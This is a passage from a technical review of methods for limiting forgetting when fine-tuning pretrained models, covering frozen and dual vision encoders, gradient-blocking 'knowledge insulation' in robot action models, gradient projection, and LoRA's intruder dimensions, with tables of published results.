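Most of the gain came from the vision encoder. Each RoboTwin 2.0 score averages 5,000 trials, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The total gain of 3.4 points is well above that, but the last 1.2 points could be due to chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

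The gains also didn't extend to every kind of robustness. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of familiar tasks, for example by moving the camera or rewording the instruction. With moved cameras, VLAct scored 73.9%, compared with 47.0% for the same VLM fine-tuned directly on the target tasks. With changed instructions, it scored 81.5%, compared with 87.0% for the directly fine-tuned model. VLAct was more sensitive to wording even though half of its language layers had stayed frozen through the intermediate stage.

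### A frozen encoder beside a trainable one

Another option is to give the model two vision encoders, one frozen and one trainable, and pass on both sets of features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, tested this on OpenVLA and π0. For an image o, the language layers receive

z = [φ_frozen(o) ‖ φ_train(o)]

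where φ_frozen and φ_train are the two encoders and ‖ joins their outputs end to end. The trainable encoder can specialise in what the robot needs, while the frozen one continues to supply the original features. π0 has a single encoder, so they duplicated it. OpenVLA already has two different encoders, so they simply froze one, which means that extra capacity can't explain its improvement.

On simulated tasks that looked like the training data, adding the frozen encoder alone raised OpenVLA's success rate from 35.0% to 55.6%. Two other changes, writing movements as ordinary digits and also training on image-and-text data, raised it to 78.2% without the frozen encoder. All three together reached 78.5%, a negligible difference over 1,200 trials.

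The frozen encoder's benefit was clearer under some altered conditions. With different backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, it raised success from 73.1% to 76.6%. When Grover and colleagues reworded the instruction to pick up a can, success fell by 15.8 points without the frozen encoder and by 5.8 with it. On a second task, moving one object near another, rewording did not lower success with or without the frozen encoder. The complete recipe also increased the time to compute an action on a real robot, from 1.53 to 2.30 seconds for OpenVLA and from 0.73 to 1.70 seconds for π0.

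### When a fully frozen backbone is enough

The most prominent robot model with a frozen backbone is NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), which keeps its VLM frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning. NVIDIA tested it by telling a humanoid robot which of two fruits on a table to put on a plate. The previous version, N1, chose the correct fruit 46.6% of the time, which is about chance, while N1.5 chose it 93.3% of the time.

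That result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. NVIDIA attributes N1.5's better language following to the freeze and a simpler connection between the vision encoder and the language layers, but it also gave N1.5 a new VLM, an additional loss and more varied data. The new VLM was better at grounding (linking words to the right objects in an image). The next version, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), no longer freezes the whole VLM. It removes four trainable layers that sat above the VLM in N1.5 and instead trains the VLM's own top four layers during pretraining. NVIDIA reports that following varied instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks remain difficult.

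Freezing is also attractive because it takes less compute. SmolVLA, a small open robot model, uses the first 16 layers of a 500-million-parameter VLM and, as *ELMO* (2026) describes, trains only the action module and the parts that connect to it. But in *When to Switch* (2026), training the backbone along with the action module raised average success on the VLABench tasks from 33.0% to 38.9%, while increasing training time on four graphics cards from 36 to 96 hours. The largest gains were on tests with unfamiliar textures (34.8% to 46.6%) and tests of instruction following (21.0% to 31.0%). Preserving the original features therefore seems not to be enough for robustness, since the frozen model should otherwise have done best on those tests.

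The gap can be much larger. In *CamAct* (2026), a model that also learns from camera motion in ordinary videos succeeded in 98.1% of LIBERO trials in its main setting and 75.6% with the backbone frozen. A frozen backbone also failed in Physical Intelligence's tests, which the next section covers.

Freezing works when the pretrained features already contain what the task needs, in a form the new module can use. In the one-feature example above, every possible output is a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so no output layer could learn a task whose answer is x₁ alone. Real robot tasks can have the same problem. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) trained action modules on frozen VLMs and found they worked only to a limited degree. The results depended on what the VLM had learned beforehand, and extra grounding training gave the best results on two of the benchmarks. This is consistent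 with GR00T N1.5, whose VLM NVIDIA tuned for grounding before freezing it.

A developer can check whether the frozen features are sufficient by training the new module on the frozen backbone and comparing it with a fully fine-tuned model on familiar data. If the scores are close, the features are probably sufficient and there is little reason to risk changing them. If the frozen version scores much lower, the developer can unfreeze some or all of the backbone and continue training. The test wastes little work, since training the new module is also the first stage of the two-stage recipe.

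## Blocking gradients from newly added modules

Freezing fails when the backbone lacks features that the new task needs. Full fine-tuning can supply them, but it also lets an untrained module pass its gradients into the pretrained weights. As a compromise, a stop-gradient between the module and the backbone blocks those gradients, while the backbone can still learn from a separate loss. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) developed this method for Physical Intelligence's robot models and named it knowledge insulation in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*.

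### Why an untrained module disrupts the backbone

Robot models need the extra module mainly for speed. A VLM can output movements as tokens, but it has to compute them one after another. π0-FAST, a Physical Intelligence model of this kind, takes about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. π0 instead attaches a 300-million-parameter action module to a 3-billion-parameter VLM, and the module computes the whole movement in a few passes. π0 can update its plan about 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST.

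The module's weights start out random, and its gradients pass through those weights to reach the backbone. The backbone changes most early in training, when the gradients are least informative. Kumar and colleagues described this same problem for new output layers.

Driess and colleagues argue that this interference weakens the model's attention to language. In one demonstration, they told π0 to clear away a spoon, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. They also tried generating continuous movements with the backbone's own weights, so only small projection layers start untrained. This design followed instructions better than π0, which fits their explanation, although reusing the backbone could help for other reasons.

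### The recipe

Knowledge insulation starts by representing each robot movement in two ways. The first is a chunk of 50 future actions, each a list of continuous values such as joint angles. The second is a short string of discrete tokens from a tokenizer called FAST. FAST describes each dimension of the chunk as a sum of waves, rounds the size of each wave, and merges common combinations into single tokens. The backbone learns to predict these tokens the same way it predicts words.

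The action module learns the continuous version by a method called flow matching. Training mixes the correct chunk a with random noise ω to give

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The module receives a_τ and predicts ω − a, the direction from the correct movement towards the noise. When the robot is running, the module starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the opposite direction, which ends at a usable movement. The discrete tokens play no part at this stage.

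The training mix also includes general vision-language data, such as captions, questions about images and object locations, along with text about what a robot should do next. For one example, the combined loss is

loss = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ) + α m_act ‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖²

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The mask mⱼ is 1 where the next token is a target, whether a word or a discrete action token, and 0 elsewhere. The second term is the module's squared error, where f is its prediction and m_act is 1 only for examples that contain robot movements. Normally α would need tuning to balance the two losses. With the gradients blocked, each term trains a different set of weights, so Driess and colleagues set α to 1.

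The block itself sits in the attention layers, the only place where the backbone and the module interact. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its activations. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Let b stand for the backbone's tokens, a for the module's tokens and sg for a stop-gradient. The module's attention weights P and output E are then

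[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ] + A)

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

where A is a mask that rules out forbidden connections. Both stop-gradients are necessary, because a gradient could otherwise reach the backbone through either the keys or the values. The backbone's own tokens never attend to the module, so their output is just E_b = P_bb V_b.

The mask also prevents the module from attending to the discrete action tokens. These tokens encode the correct movement, so a module that could attend to them during training would learn to copy an answer that isn't available when the robot is running.

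Driess and colleagues state that the block makes sense "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions. The block removes the backbone's only training signal about which features the module needs, and training on captions wouldn't replace it, since a caption rarely depends on the exact angle of a gripper. Without another signal, the module would face much the same limits as one on a frozen backbone. Training the backbone to predict discrete tokens for the same movements gives it its own gradient, and activations that predict those tokens well should contain most of what the module needs.

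### Results from Physical Intelligence

Driess and colleagues tested the recipe on real robots, with 10 episodes per task for each model. In one task, a two-armed robot had to fold a shirt. In another, a single arm had to open a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar room, put objects in it and close it. With a frozen backbone, performance was 0%. Physical Intelligence's companion article, *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), gives p-values for comparing the full recipe with each alternative. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

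| Alternative | Main difference from the recipe | Shirt folding | Items in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | No block | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| π0-FAST | No action module | 0.782 | 0.030 |
| π0 | No discrete tokens and no block | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen backbone | No training of the backbone | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The recipe had the highest average on both tasks. The evidence that it beats π0 and a frozen backbone is strong, but the evidence that blocking gradients helps is weak. Only the first row isolates the effect of blocking, and one of its two p-values is just under the conventional 0.05 threshold while the other is above it, out of eight comparisons in total.

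On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the recipe to reach similar performance. Training on both kinds of action takes about 20% more compute per step, so the recipe would still need only about a sixth of π0's total compute. However, it learned about as quickly as π0-FAST, which has discrete tokens but no action module to block, so the speed seems to come mostly from the tokens. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with a simpler tokenizer that assigns a token to each rounded number, the results were worse but still better than training on continuous actions alone.

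On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, the recipe scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an error of 0.09. These gaps are too small to rank the three models. In the LIBERO simulations, the recipe set records on two groups of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial (98.0%) and LIBERO-90 (96.0%). On LIBERO-10, which consists of long tasks, it scored 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for another model, OpenVLA-OFT, and 85.2% for π0.

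### The block and the mixed-in data

The recipe protects the backbone's knowledge in two ways, by blocking gradients and by including general vision-language data in training, and Driess and colleagues tested each without the other. Blocking gradients clearly improved language following over joint training when the general data was left out. It made less difference when the data was included, because jointly trained models could then also follow language well.

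The same pattern appeared when a mobile robot had to move objects it had never encountered in training. The general data improved generalization the most, and blocking the gradients helped significantly when those data were missing. The two protections seem to be partial substitutes, so the block will probably help less when a developer already mixes in plenty of general data.

Neither protection makes a robot follow instructions every time. Driess and colleagues report that their model still sometimes fails to do so, probably because the scene alone is often enough to predict the task in the training data.

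### Tests by other groups

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of gradient blocking in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* They trained models for simulated driving and simulated robot arms, with and without the block, and with and without discrete action tokens. For driving, they also varied the order of training: they trained the VLM and the action module together throughout, or trained only one of them for the first 100,000 of 300,000 steps. All versions also trained on general vision-language data, which made up about half of the mix for driving and for the π0.5 design, and 10% for the MolmoAct2 design.

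The table shows how much of the route the car completed, averaged over 827 scenes, and how much of the task the arm completed, averaged over 150 episodes.

| Progress (%) | Tokens, block | Tokens, no block | No tokens, block | No tokens, no block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, trained together | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Driving, VLM first | 64.8 | 64.6 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Driving, module first | 59.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
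| Arm, π0.5 design | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Arm, MolmoAct2 design | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

The two columns without tokens support the condition that Driess and colleagues attached to their method. When the backbone had no action loss of its own, blocking the gradients lowered progress in every row, by up to 23 points.

The columns with tokens are less favourable to the method. When both parts trained together from the start, as knowledge insulation recommends, the block still lowered scores by 10 points in driving, 11 in the π0.5 design and 2 in the MolmoAct2 design. In the staged driving runs, where the VLM trained on action tokens first, the block made no difference to progress, but the models without it had higher rates of at-fault collisions.

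A developer could easily have missed that blocking the gradients hurt performance. When Hancock and colleagues compared predicted paths with recorded drives, the block made little difference as long as the model had action tokens. The harm appeared only when the model drove a simulated car, where its errors affected the situations it faced next.

The block didn't clearly protect language either. The driving models explain their decisions in text. When they used action tokens and joint training, 64.7% of explanations passed an automatic check with the block and 64.9% without it. But this measures only explanations of driving, in models that also trained on general data, and Hancock and colleagues don't claim that it represents the VLM's wider abilities. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

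X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) similarly compares four versions on five real-robot tasks. All four started from the same pretrained VLM and also trained on general vision-language data.

| Training method | Average task progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Action tokens, no block | 57.0 |
| Action tokens, block removed partway through | 49.6 |
| No action tokens, no block | 36.6 |
| Action tokens, block throughout | 31.9 |

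The version with the block throughout training scored lowest on all five tasks, and its action module fitted even the training data less well. It scored only slightly better than the other versions on questions about images. After early training, the action module's loss accounted for only about 5% of the change in the backbone's weights. X Square Robot concludes that this small contribution still matters for precise control. However, its tokens come from a learned tokenizer instead of FAST and may leave out different details of the movement.

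General data may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Driess and colleagues. The unfavourable tests all included it, and Physical Intelligence had also found the block less useful for language when it was included. Results from Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, fit this explanation. They trained a two-armed robot with and without the block, and with and without a second task of naming the next step in words. All versions had discrete action tokens. The success rates, over 150 episodes for each version, were as follows.

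| Success (%) | Block | No block |
|---|---|---|
| Also names the next step | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| Actions only | 26.0 | 17.3 |

Blocking the gradients added 8.7 points when the model had no other language training but only 3.3 when it did. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the second gain could easily be noise and even the first isn't conclusive. The model also started from π0.5, whose action module had already been trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about the disruption a randomly initialized module causes.

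If random weights cause the damage, training the module first should make the block unnecessary. The two-stage recipe of Xu and colleagues, described in the previous section, provides a test. After the first stage, they either kept blocking the robot loss's gradients from reaching the VLM or let them through. Without the block, success was higher for unfamiliar objects (84% versus 74%), about the same for unfamiliar containers (92% versus 90%), and slightly lower when both the objects and the surroundings were unfamiliar (58% versus 62%). On LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or changes which object the instruction names, removing the block raised average success from 19% to 27%.

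Hancock and colleagues' driving results don't fit this account as well. Their best driving model used a randomly initialized action module, joint training from the start, and no gradient block. Perhaps the general data prevented most of the damage, or perhaps early interference matters less when training lasts 300,000 steps. Neither study distinguishes between these possibilities.

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the clearest benefit that year, using a different kind of module. It added a network that predicts where the gripper will next touch something, and fed that network's features to the action module. The action loss trained the whole robot model, so the backbone always received a training signal from the main task. The stop-gradient blocked only the contact-prediction loss from reaching the backbone.

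| LIBERO success (%) | Average | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No added network | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Added network, block | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Added network, no block | 85.5 | 62.0 |

Without the block, the robot performed worse with the extra network than with no extra network. Most of the loss was on the Goal tasks, which depend heavily on the instruction. Success on tasks with distinct objects was 100%, so the robot could still move well. An and colleagues ran each version once, and the run without the block came from an earlier configuration, but a 34-point gap on 500 trials is hard to attribute to chance alone.

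Other groups have adopted knowledge insulation with less evidence. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a robot model for scientific laboratories. It reports that training the VLM directly on the flow-matching loss made the VLM's representations less reliable, so it combines the gradient block with FAST tokens.

Blocking gradients is most attractive when an added module has an auxiliary job, or when the developer has little general data to mix in. With an action module and plenty of general data, it can hurt performance more than it helps preserve knowledge. Since it requires only a small code change, a developer can train with and without it and compare both the new task and the old abilities.

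### Redirecting gradients instead of blocking them

A stop-gradient discards the useful part of the module's gradient along with the harmful part. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) tries to remove only the harmful part, using a summary of the original model's activations to identify which changes would damage the backbone.

Before fine-tuning, AEGIS runs the original VLM on 3,000 questions about images and records the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of each activation in every language layer. This takes about five minutes. During fine-tuning, it computes the same statistics on each batch of robot data and measures their distance from the stored ones:

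D = (1/d) ‖μ − μ₀‖² + (1/d) ‖σ − σ₀‖²

where d is the number of activations in the layer. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two bell curves in each dimension, averaged over the dimensions. AEGIS never adds this distance to the training loss. It adds up D over the layers and uses the gradient only as a reference direction.

Let g be a layer's gradient from the robot task and r its gradient from the total distance. If g · r is zero or positive, a small step on the robot task doesn't increase the distance, and AEGIS leaves g alone. If g · r is negative, AEGIS replaces g with

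g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) r

which is perpendicular to r. By the first-order formula in the first section, a small step of gradient descent along this new direction leaves the distance unchanged.

The two-weight model shows why this can work better than a penalty. After one unprotected step, the weights are (1.2, 1) and the old output has risen from 2 to 2.2. The new task's gradient is now (−1.8, 0). For r, we can use the gradient of the old example's loss, which is (0.2, 0.2). Their dot product is −0.36, so the method projects the task gradient to (−0.9, 0.9). Training then raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount until they reach (3, −0.8). The new output is exactly 3, and the old one stays at 2.2. Neither freezing nor the squared penalty could come this close to fitting both examples.

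Singh compared AEGIS with three alternatives on PaliGemma2, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, using robot data from LIBERO and no general data. The test was OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge.

| Method | OK-VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 60.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.36 |
| LoRA | 59.32 |
| Stop-gradient with FAST tokens | 59.61 |
| AEGIS | 60.23 |

AEGIS kept the original accuracy, and its action module learned about as fast as with full fine-tuning. At an average step, about half of the layers had a conflict, but the projection removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length. Singh argues that this small component causes most of the damage because it accumulates over many steps. The second gradient calculation made training about 40% slower.

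The comparison is less decisive than it looks because Singh trained the backbone in the stop-gradient version with a quarter of the learning rate used for AEGIS, so the two methods didn't have an equal chance to learn or to forget. All runs lasted only 1,500 steps, with eight examples per step. Singh also measured the models' error on recorded movements but never tested them controlling a robot, even in simulation. Hancock and colleagues' driving results show that a small difference in prediction error can accompany a large difference in control.

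The reference direction also has a weakness. AEGIS compares activations on robot data with stored activations on ordinary images and questions, and these would differ even if the model never changed. In Singh's run, the total distance stayed between 712 and 758, so most of it may reflect this difference in inputs rather than forgetting. Comparing the original and current models on the same inputs would measure drift more directly. Singh also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient after the projection. The resulting step is no longer exactly perpendicular to r, so the guarantee about small steps is only approximate.

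### Language models with no added module

Knowledge insulation doesn't carry over to most language model fine-tuning, which adds no new module. The new task uses the same output layer as pretraining, and gradients from its loss have to reach the weights that the developer wants to change. A stop-gradient below the output layer would freeze everything beneath it, because there is no second loss to train the backbone.

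Blocking gradients also addresses a problem that a model with no new modules mostly doesn't have, because its output layer is already trained and its gradients don't depend on random starting weights. The remaining damage comes from the narrow data. Hancock and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning on narrow robot data can degrade a VLM however the gradients from the action module are routed. Knowledge insulation trains the backbone on action tokens with an ordinary next-token loss, which is a form of narrow fine-tuning. X Square Robot found in pilot runs that this loss could substantially lower scores on image-and-text tests when the training mix had too little data about what robots see. In Singh's experiment, the stop-gradient version still lost about half a point on OK-VQA when trained without general data.

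The method should be useful when a developer attaches a new module to a language model, such as a classifier that flags dangerous requests or a network that scores answers. If the model has to keep writing well, a stop-gradient can prevent the new module from changing the backbone, while the usual text loss continues to train it. As with robots, if the frozen or separately trained features don't contain what the classifier needs, it will perform poorly, and some of its gradient will have to reach the backbone.

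Gradient projection has no such restriction, since it needs only a task gradient and some measure of damage. A developer could apply it to an ordinary language model by using the loss on a sample of old data as that measure, as in the two-weight example. Yang and colleagues' selective freezing, from the first section, is similar and also relies on old data to detect conflicts. Singh's results come only from a VLM with an action module, so they don't show how well the activation-based version would preserve instruction following or refusals in a chat model.

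## Low-rank adapters (LoRA) and how much they forget

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. Developers choose it mainly to save memory, but many also expect it to protect old abilities. It did so in some experiments, but in others it caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning or more, probably in large part because of the choice of learning rate.

### How an adapter changes the model

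Let W be a pretrained weight matrix with m rows and n columns. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the total.

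Most implementations fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the model starts out unchanged. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. The second is zero at first because B is zero. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, the first step therefore changes the weights by

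−η(α/r)² GAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change them by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA confines the change to r random input directions.

In the two-weight model from the first section, this changes the second weight, even though the new example supplies no gradient for it. With r = α = 1, B is a single number b and A is a pair (a₁, a₂), which we start at (1, 1). To fit the new example, b × a₁ has to reach 2. By the same arithmetic as in the one-feature example, b ends at about 1.25 and a₁ at about 1.60, while a₂ stays at 1. The correction is then (2, 1.25), and the old output rises from 2 to 5.25, compared with 4 under full fine-tuning. If A had started at (1, −1), the old output would have ended at 2.75, so the direction of the change to the second weight depends on A's random starting values. In a large matrix, the effect is usually much weaker because a random direction overlaps little with most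 old inputs, but training few numbers doesn't guarantee a small change in old behaviour.

The original weights remain in storage, so switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly. One server can hold a single model and many adapters, so a company can send only the narrow requests through the adapter and everything else to the original. While the adapter is on, though, every input passes through W′, and the adapted model can still forget.

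### Where the claim comes from

The idea that LoRA protects old abilities comes mainly from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Dan Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using either questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times) or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text for each subject. The adapters covered all attention and feedforward matrices, with α set to twice the rank.

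The table gives the new-task score, then the average of three older multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| New task / old tests (%) | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions, four passes | 35.8 / 65.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 47.0 / 51.2 |
| Mathematics questions, four passes | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |
| Code text, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 / 63.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
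| Mathematics text, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 / 63.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |

LoRA compared best with full fine-tuning on the code questions, where at rank 256 it learned slightly more and scored 12 points higher on the old tests. It had no such advantage on mathematics. After two passes through the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had already scored 64.1 on the new task, higher than the rank-256 adapter, and 59.9 on the old tests, the same as the adapter. On mathematical text, full fine-tuning learned 9 points more than LoRA and forgot no more. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA offered the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, so the paper's title is broader than its results.

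Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments favoured full fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate. They found the same when they trained Llama-2-7B on these mathematics questions, which agrees with the second row of the table. They didn't repeat the code experiment at this size.

### When LoRA did no better, or worse

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, trained the 14-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 178 official clinical guidelines from Brazil's public health system. They had language models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers. One model produced a corpus of 18 million tokens, and four together produced about 70 million. The researchers trained Qwen on each corpus for three passes. The five old tests cover other medical questions in Portuguese, Brazilian university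 entrance exams and IFEval.

| Accuracy (%) | Open clinical questions | True/false clinical statements | IFEval | Average of five old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9 | 59.4 | 79.7 | 68.8 |
| Smaller corpus, full fine-tuning | 66.3 | 69.6 | 75.8 | 66.9 |
| Smaller corpus, LoRA | 65.2 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.8 |
| Larger corpus, full fine-tuning | 86.3 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| Larger corpus, LoRA | 77.1 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 61.1 |

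LoRA learned less and forgot more on both corpora. Full fine-tuning on the larger corpus kept a higher average on the old tests than LoRA on the smaller one, although it gained 21 points more on the open questions. The 3.7-point IFEval gap on the larger corpus could be due to chance, since the test has only 541 prompts, but the 7.2-point gap on the smaller one probably isn't.

The comparison's weak point is its LoRA configuration, because poorly chosen settings could account for the whole result. Abonizio and colleagues give no rank or learning rate for these LoRA runs, though they state a rank of 32 for a later reinforcement-learning stage. They also report only one run of each method per corpus.

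Two other comparisons found that LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot similar amounts. Yang and colleagues, who studied opposing gradients in Qwen and Llama models, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on benchmark questions it had got wrong. Full fine-tuning and a rank-16 adapter on the attention layers each learned 168 MMLU questions, while full fine-tuning forgot 188 and the adapter forgot 176. On medical questions, LoRA forgot slightly more than full fine-tuning, 286 against 264. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting with adapters on all linear layers. The paper suggests that translation requires a smaller change than code or mathematics because the models could already translate well.

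### Intruder dimensions

One explanation for LoRA's failures concerns the shape of the correction. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The directions are called singular vectors and the multipliers singular values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning adjusted the existing pieces slightly. LoRA often added a new piece with a large singular value, pointing in a direction unlike any of the originals. They call it an intruder dimension and define it as a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix for which

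maxᵢ cos(y, uᵢ) < ε

where ε is a chosen threshold such as 0.5. The original vectors span the whole space, so it may seem that y must resemble at least one of them. But in 4,096 dimensions a vector can have a cosine of only 1/√4096, about 0.016, with every one.

They then trained RoBERTa, a small text encoder, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using rank-8 adapters at several learning rates. Runs with more intruders had a higher loss on pretraining text, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but the number of intruders was not related to accuracy on the new task. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at moderate learning rates, even when their accuracy was equal, but forgot more at high learning rates.

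To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix after training. The table shows the effect on Llama-2-7B adapters from Biderman's group, with the percentage change in new-task accuracy first, then the percentage change in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

| Accuracy / forgetting (% change) | Intruders cut to 70% | Intruders cut to 50% |
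|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −6.6 / −40.4 |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | +1.8 / −25.2 |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −0.6 / −24.4 |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −1.3 / −10.2 |

In most rows, shrinking the intruders slightly removes some of the forgetting and does little harm. As a control, shrinking original pieces of similar size in RoBERTa made forgetting worse. This shows that the original pieces matter, but not whether intruders are more harmful than the rest of LoRA's correction.

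Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, come closer to settling that. They calculate how strong a correction has to be before an intruder appears. For a square matrix with p singular values, the threshold for the correction's largest singular value is

θ = 1 / [(1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)]

with z slightly above the largest σᵢ. Every term in the sum is at least 1/z, so θ can't exceed z, and it falls when many singular values crowd near the top. A correction can be large overall and stay under the threshold if it spreads over many directions, as full fine-tuning does. When Xie and Alanwar compared corrections of equal overall size, layers above the predicted threshold carried up to 240 times more forgetting than layers below it.

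Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers does equally well (83%), although that requires measuring the thresholds first. The ranking of layers within a model is more informative. At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of the layers in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral, so a recipe that is safe on one model can evidently be harmful on another.

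A high rank doesn't guarantee that an adapter spreads its correction over many directions. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), a rank-2048 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an effective rank (the estimated number of directions that carry the correction) of only 467, compared with 1,843 for ordinary training of the same type of matrix. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text was 12.2 with LoRA and 9.2 with ordinary training. Adding a penalty that spread the correction over more directions lowered LoRA's perplexity to 9.3 and slightly improved its fit to the new data.

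Intruders can also accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and LoRA at every rank forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar encoder, which lost an average of 0.6 points on earlier tasks with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

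Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions explain their clinical results. They didn't look for any in their models, so this remains a guess.

### When forgetting sets in

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024, presented at ICML 2026), Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard asked how large a correction has to be before a model's representations take a different path through its layers. They replaced the transformer with a much simpler system, in which the same attention head repeats at every layer. Tokens then behave like particles that attract one another and gather into clusters as they pass through the layers. If the correction moves the clusters, the later parts of the model receive different inputs, and they treat this change as a stand-in for forgetting.

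In one version of the system, the tokens gather along the direction that the value matrix V stretches most. Let the gap be the difference between this stretch and the next largest. For a symmetric correction, the tokens still gather near the old direction if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

where a is the extra stretch along the old direction, b is how far the correction tips that direction towards others, and E is the correction's effect among those others. In two dimensions, with a and E at zero and b at 0.1, a gap of 1 satisfies the condition and the leading direction turns by about 6 degrees. With a gap of 0.1 the condition fails, and the same correction turns it by 32 degrees. How much a correction damages therefore depends on the matrix it modifies as well as on its size.

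Depth matters too. A small correction can leave the clusters intact for many layers and break them later, as its effects build up.

Koubbi and colleagues tested these ideas on a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters. When they added random matrices, the loss on general text rose sharply past a certain matrix size, and ranks from 4 to 256 gave the same curve. With trained adapters, the loss depended on rank as well as size, which the theory doesn't predict. Training had aligned the adapters with the model's dominant directions more than chance would. They also measured the distance between the adapted and original activations at each layer, as a fraction of the original's size. The first layer where this fraction exceeded 0.2 moved from about layer 28 at the start of training to about layer 16 at the end.

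The theory doesn't model how training produces the correction, so it can't predict which adapter will forget. It does give a reason to monitor the correction's size, which grows with the learning rate and the number of steps.

### What could explain the disagreement

Learning rates differ between these experiments more than you would guess from their conclusions. The table shows the ratio of LoRA's learning rate to the full fine-tuning learning rate in the same experiment. The Llama rows are for rank 256.

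| Model and data | Learning rate, LoRA ÷ full | LoRA's lead on old tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, code text | 1 | +7.2 |
| Llama 2, code questions | 2 | +11.9 |
| Llama 2, mathematics text | 4 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2, mathematics questions | 5 | +0.9 |
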